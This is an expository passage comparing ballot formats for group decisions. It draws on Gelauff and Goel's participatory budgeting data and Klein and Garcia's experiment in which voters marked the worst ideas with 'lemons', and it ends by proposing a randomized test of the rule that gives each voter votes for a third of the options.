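Participatory budgeting allows a closer comparison, because in some of the cities that Gelauff and Goel studied, residents who had finished the official ballot could fill in a second one for research that listed the same projects in a different format. Most who did took it seriously. The typical voter's first ballot overlapped with their own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's.

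Gelauff and Goel compared the cost of the projects each person chose on two kinds of ballot. Across 17 elections, about 5,200 people filled in both. One ballot let them mark up to a fixed number of projects, and the other, a budget ballot, let them choose any number of projects whose total cost fitted the budget. On average, the projects people marked on the fixed-number ballot were more expensive, by about 4% of the whole budget. The difference was statistically significant in 13 elections, and significant in the opposite direction in two others.

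The explanation seems to be the cheap projects people choose. After choosing the large projects they want, people with a budget ballot have some money left, which they can spend only on something small. People with a fixed number of votes have no such reason to pick small projects. The cost of each person's most expensive choice showed no consistent pattern, rising significantly in five elections and falling significantly in five.

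Part of the effect comes from the limits themselves, whatever the screen shows. In the 31 elections with ranked ballots, Gelauff and Goel compared each voter's top four projects with those the same ranking would have selected within the budget. In 23 elections, more voters had costlier choices with four votes than had cheaper ones, while in only two did more voters have cheaper choices. When a group shortlists projects of very different sizes, a cap on the *number* of marks is likely to favour large ones.

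Asking for a ranking made much less difference. In 11 elections, the same people both marked projects and ranked some. Gelauff and Goel cut each ranking to the number of projects that the person had marked. The average cost of the chosen projects then differed between the two methods by about 0.5% of the budget. The difference was significant in only three elections, and in one of those it went in the opposite direction to the other two.

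These comparisons involved real voters and real projects, unlike the experiment with online workers described earlier. But in 16 of the 17 elections, people marked projects first and did the budget ballot second, so what they learned or remembered from the first may have affected the second. People willing to vote twice may also differ from those who stop after the official ballot. Finally, two formats can lead people to choose projects that cost the same but are otherwise quite different, and none of these figures indicates which projects were better.

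### Looking for the worst ideas

Testing which ballot identifies better options requires an independent measure of quality. To get one, Klein and Garcia (2015), in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, first had a panel of experts rate 48 ideas for making a university research laboratory more productive. Nineteen of the ideas each received a rating of good or excellent from at least three experts.

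Past and present members of the laboratory then tried to identify those 19. Klein and Garcia divided the members into three matched groups of about 20 and paid them for accuracy. One group rated every idea from 1 to 5. Another distributed ten "stars" among the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent, and the third distributed ten "lemons" among the ideas they thought least likely to be excellent. People could put several stars or lemons on the same idea.

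Klein and Garcia measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score equals the share of all pairs of one good idea and one other idea in which the good idea ranks higher.

| Method | Accuracy | Average minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 |
| Rating all 48 ideas | 0.74 | 75 |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 |

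Of the 551 such pairs, the lemons ranked about 490 correctly and the stars about 340. The differences in accuracy were all statistically significant. Stars and lemons each took about a third as long as the ratings.

Klein and Garcia suggest that a good idea has to be useful, feasible and affordable, and few people can judge all three. One clear fault is enough to reject an idea, so each person can contribute by pointing out the faults they are qualified to spot. If they are right, this matters for the earlier calculations about how many votes to allow, because the Mallows model assumes that people distinguish neighbouring options as easily at the bottom of the order as at the top. Where options at the bottom are easier to tell apart, the model underestimates the value of ballots that record rejections.

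One laboratory experiment with about 20 people per method is weak evidence for a general rule. The stars also differed from an ordinary limited vote, because people could put several on one idea. The target was also broad, since the experts had accepted 40% of the pool. Finding the best five ideas is a different task from separating the better ideas from the worse ones, and lemons don't help rank the ideas that nobody rejects.

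Group size also matters. Twenty people with ten lemons each have 200 for 48 ideas, about four per idea. Twelve jurors with ten lemons each have only 120 for 200 books, fewer than one per book, which leads to the same ties as when a small jury only records rejections. Lemons look most promising for an early round that removes obvious failures before another ballot picks the shortlist.

*When Crowds Give You Lemons* (2018) describes two related faults of crowd voting: it often fails to separate mediocre ideas from excellent ones, and some ideas get most of the attention while others "starve". Its method, DBLemons, keeps the votes against the worst ideas and is also meant to spread attention more evenly. Attention was uneven in the EteRNA vote too, and choosing between votes for the best ideas (stars) and votes against the worst (lemons) won't fix that if people never see most of the pool.

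### Votes for a third of the options

Workshop organisers often give each person votes for a third of the options, so 30 ideas would mean ten votes each. There seems to be no controlled test of this rule. Klein and Garcia gave everybody ten votes for 48 ideas, about a fifth, and did not vary the number. The budgeting cities chose their own caps, so any difference in results between caps could be due to other differences between the cities.

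Indirect evidence suggests that the rule is reasonable for small pools. It gives each person four votes for 12 options and about seven for 20, fairly close to what Garg and colleagues' equation gives for four places. With 200 options it would give each person 67 votes, and none of the elections or experiments used a ballot nearly that large.

The rule would be fairly easy to test. An organiser with a few hundred voters could randomly assign them to vote for up to a tenth, a third or half of the options, and have experts rate all the options separately. Random assignment would remove the differences between cities that make the existing comparisons unreliable, and the experts' ratings would show which group chose better options. Until someone runs such a test, a third is only a convenient number within a plausible range.
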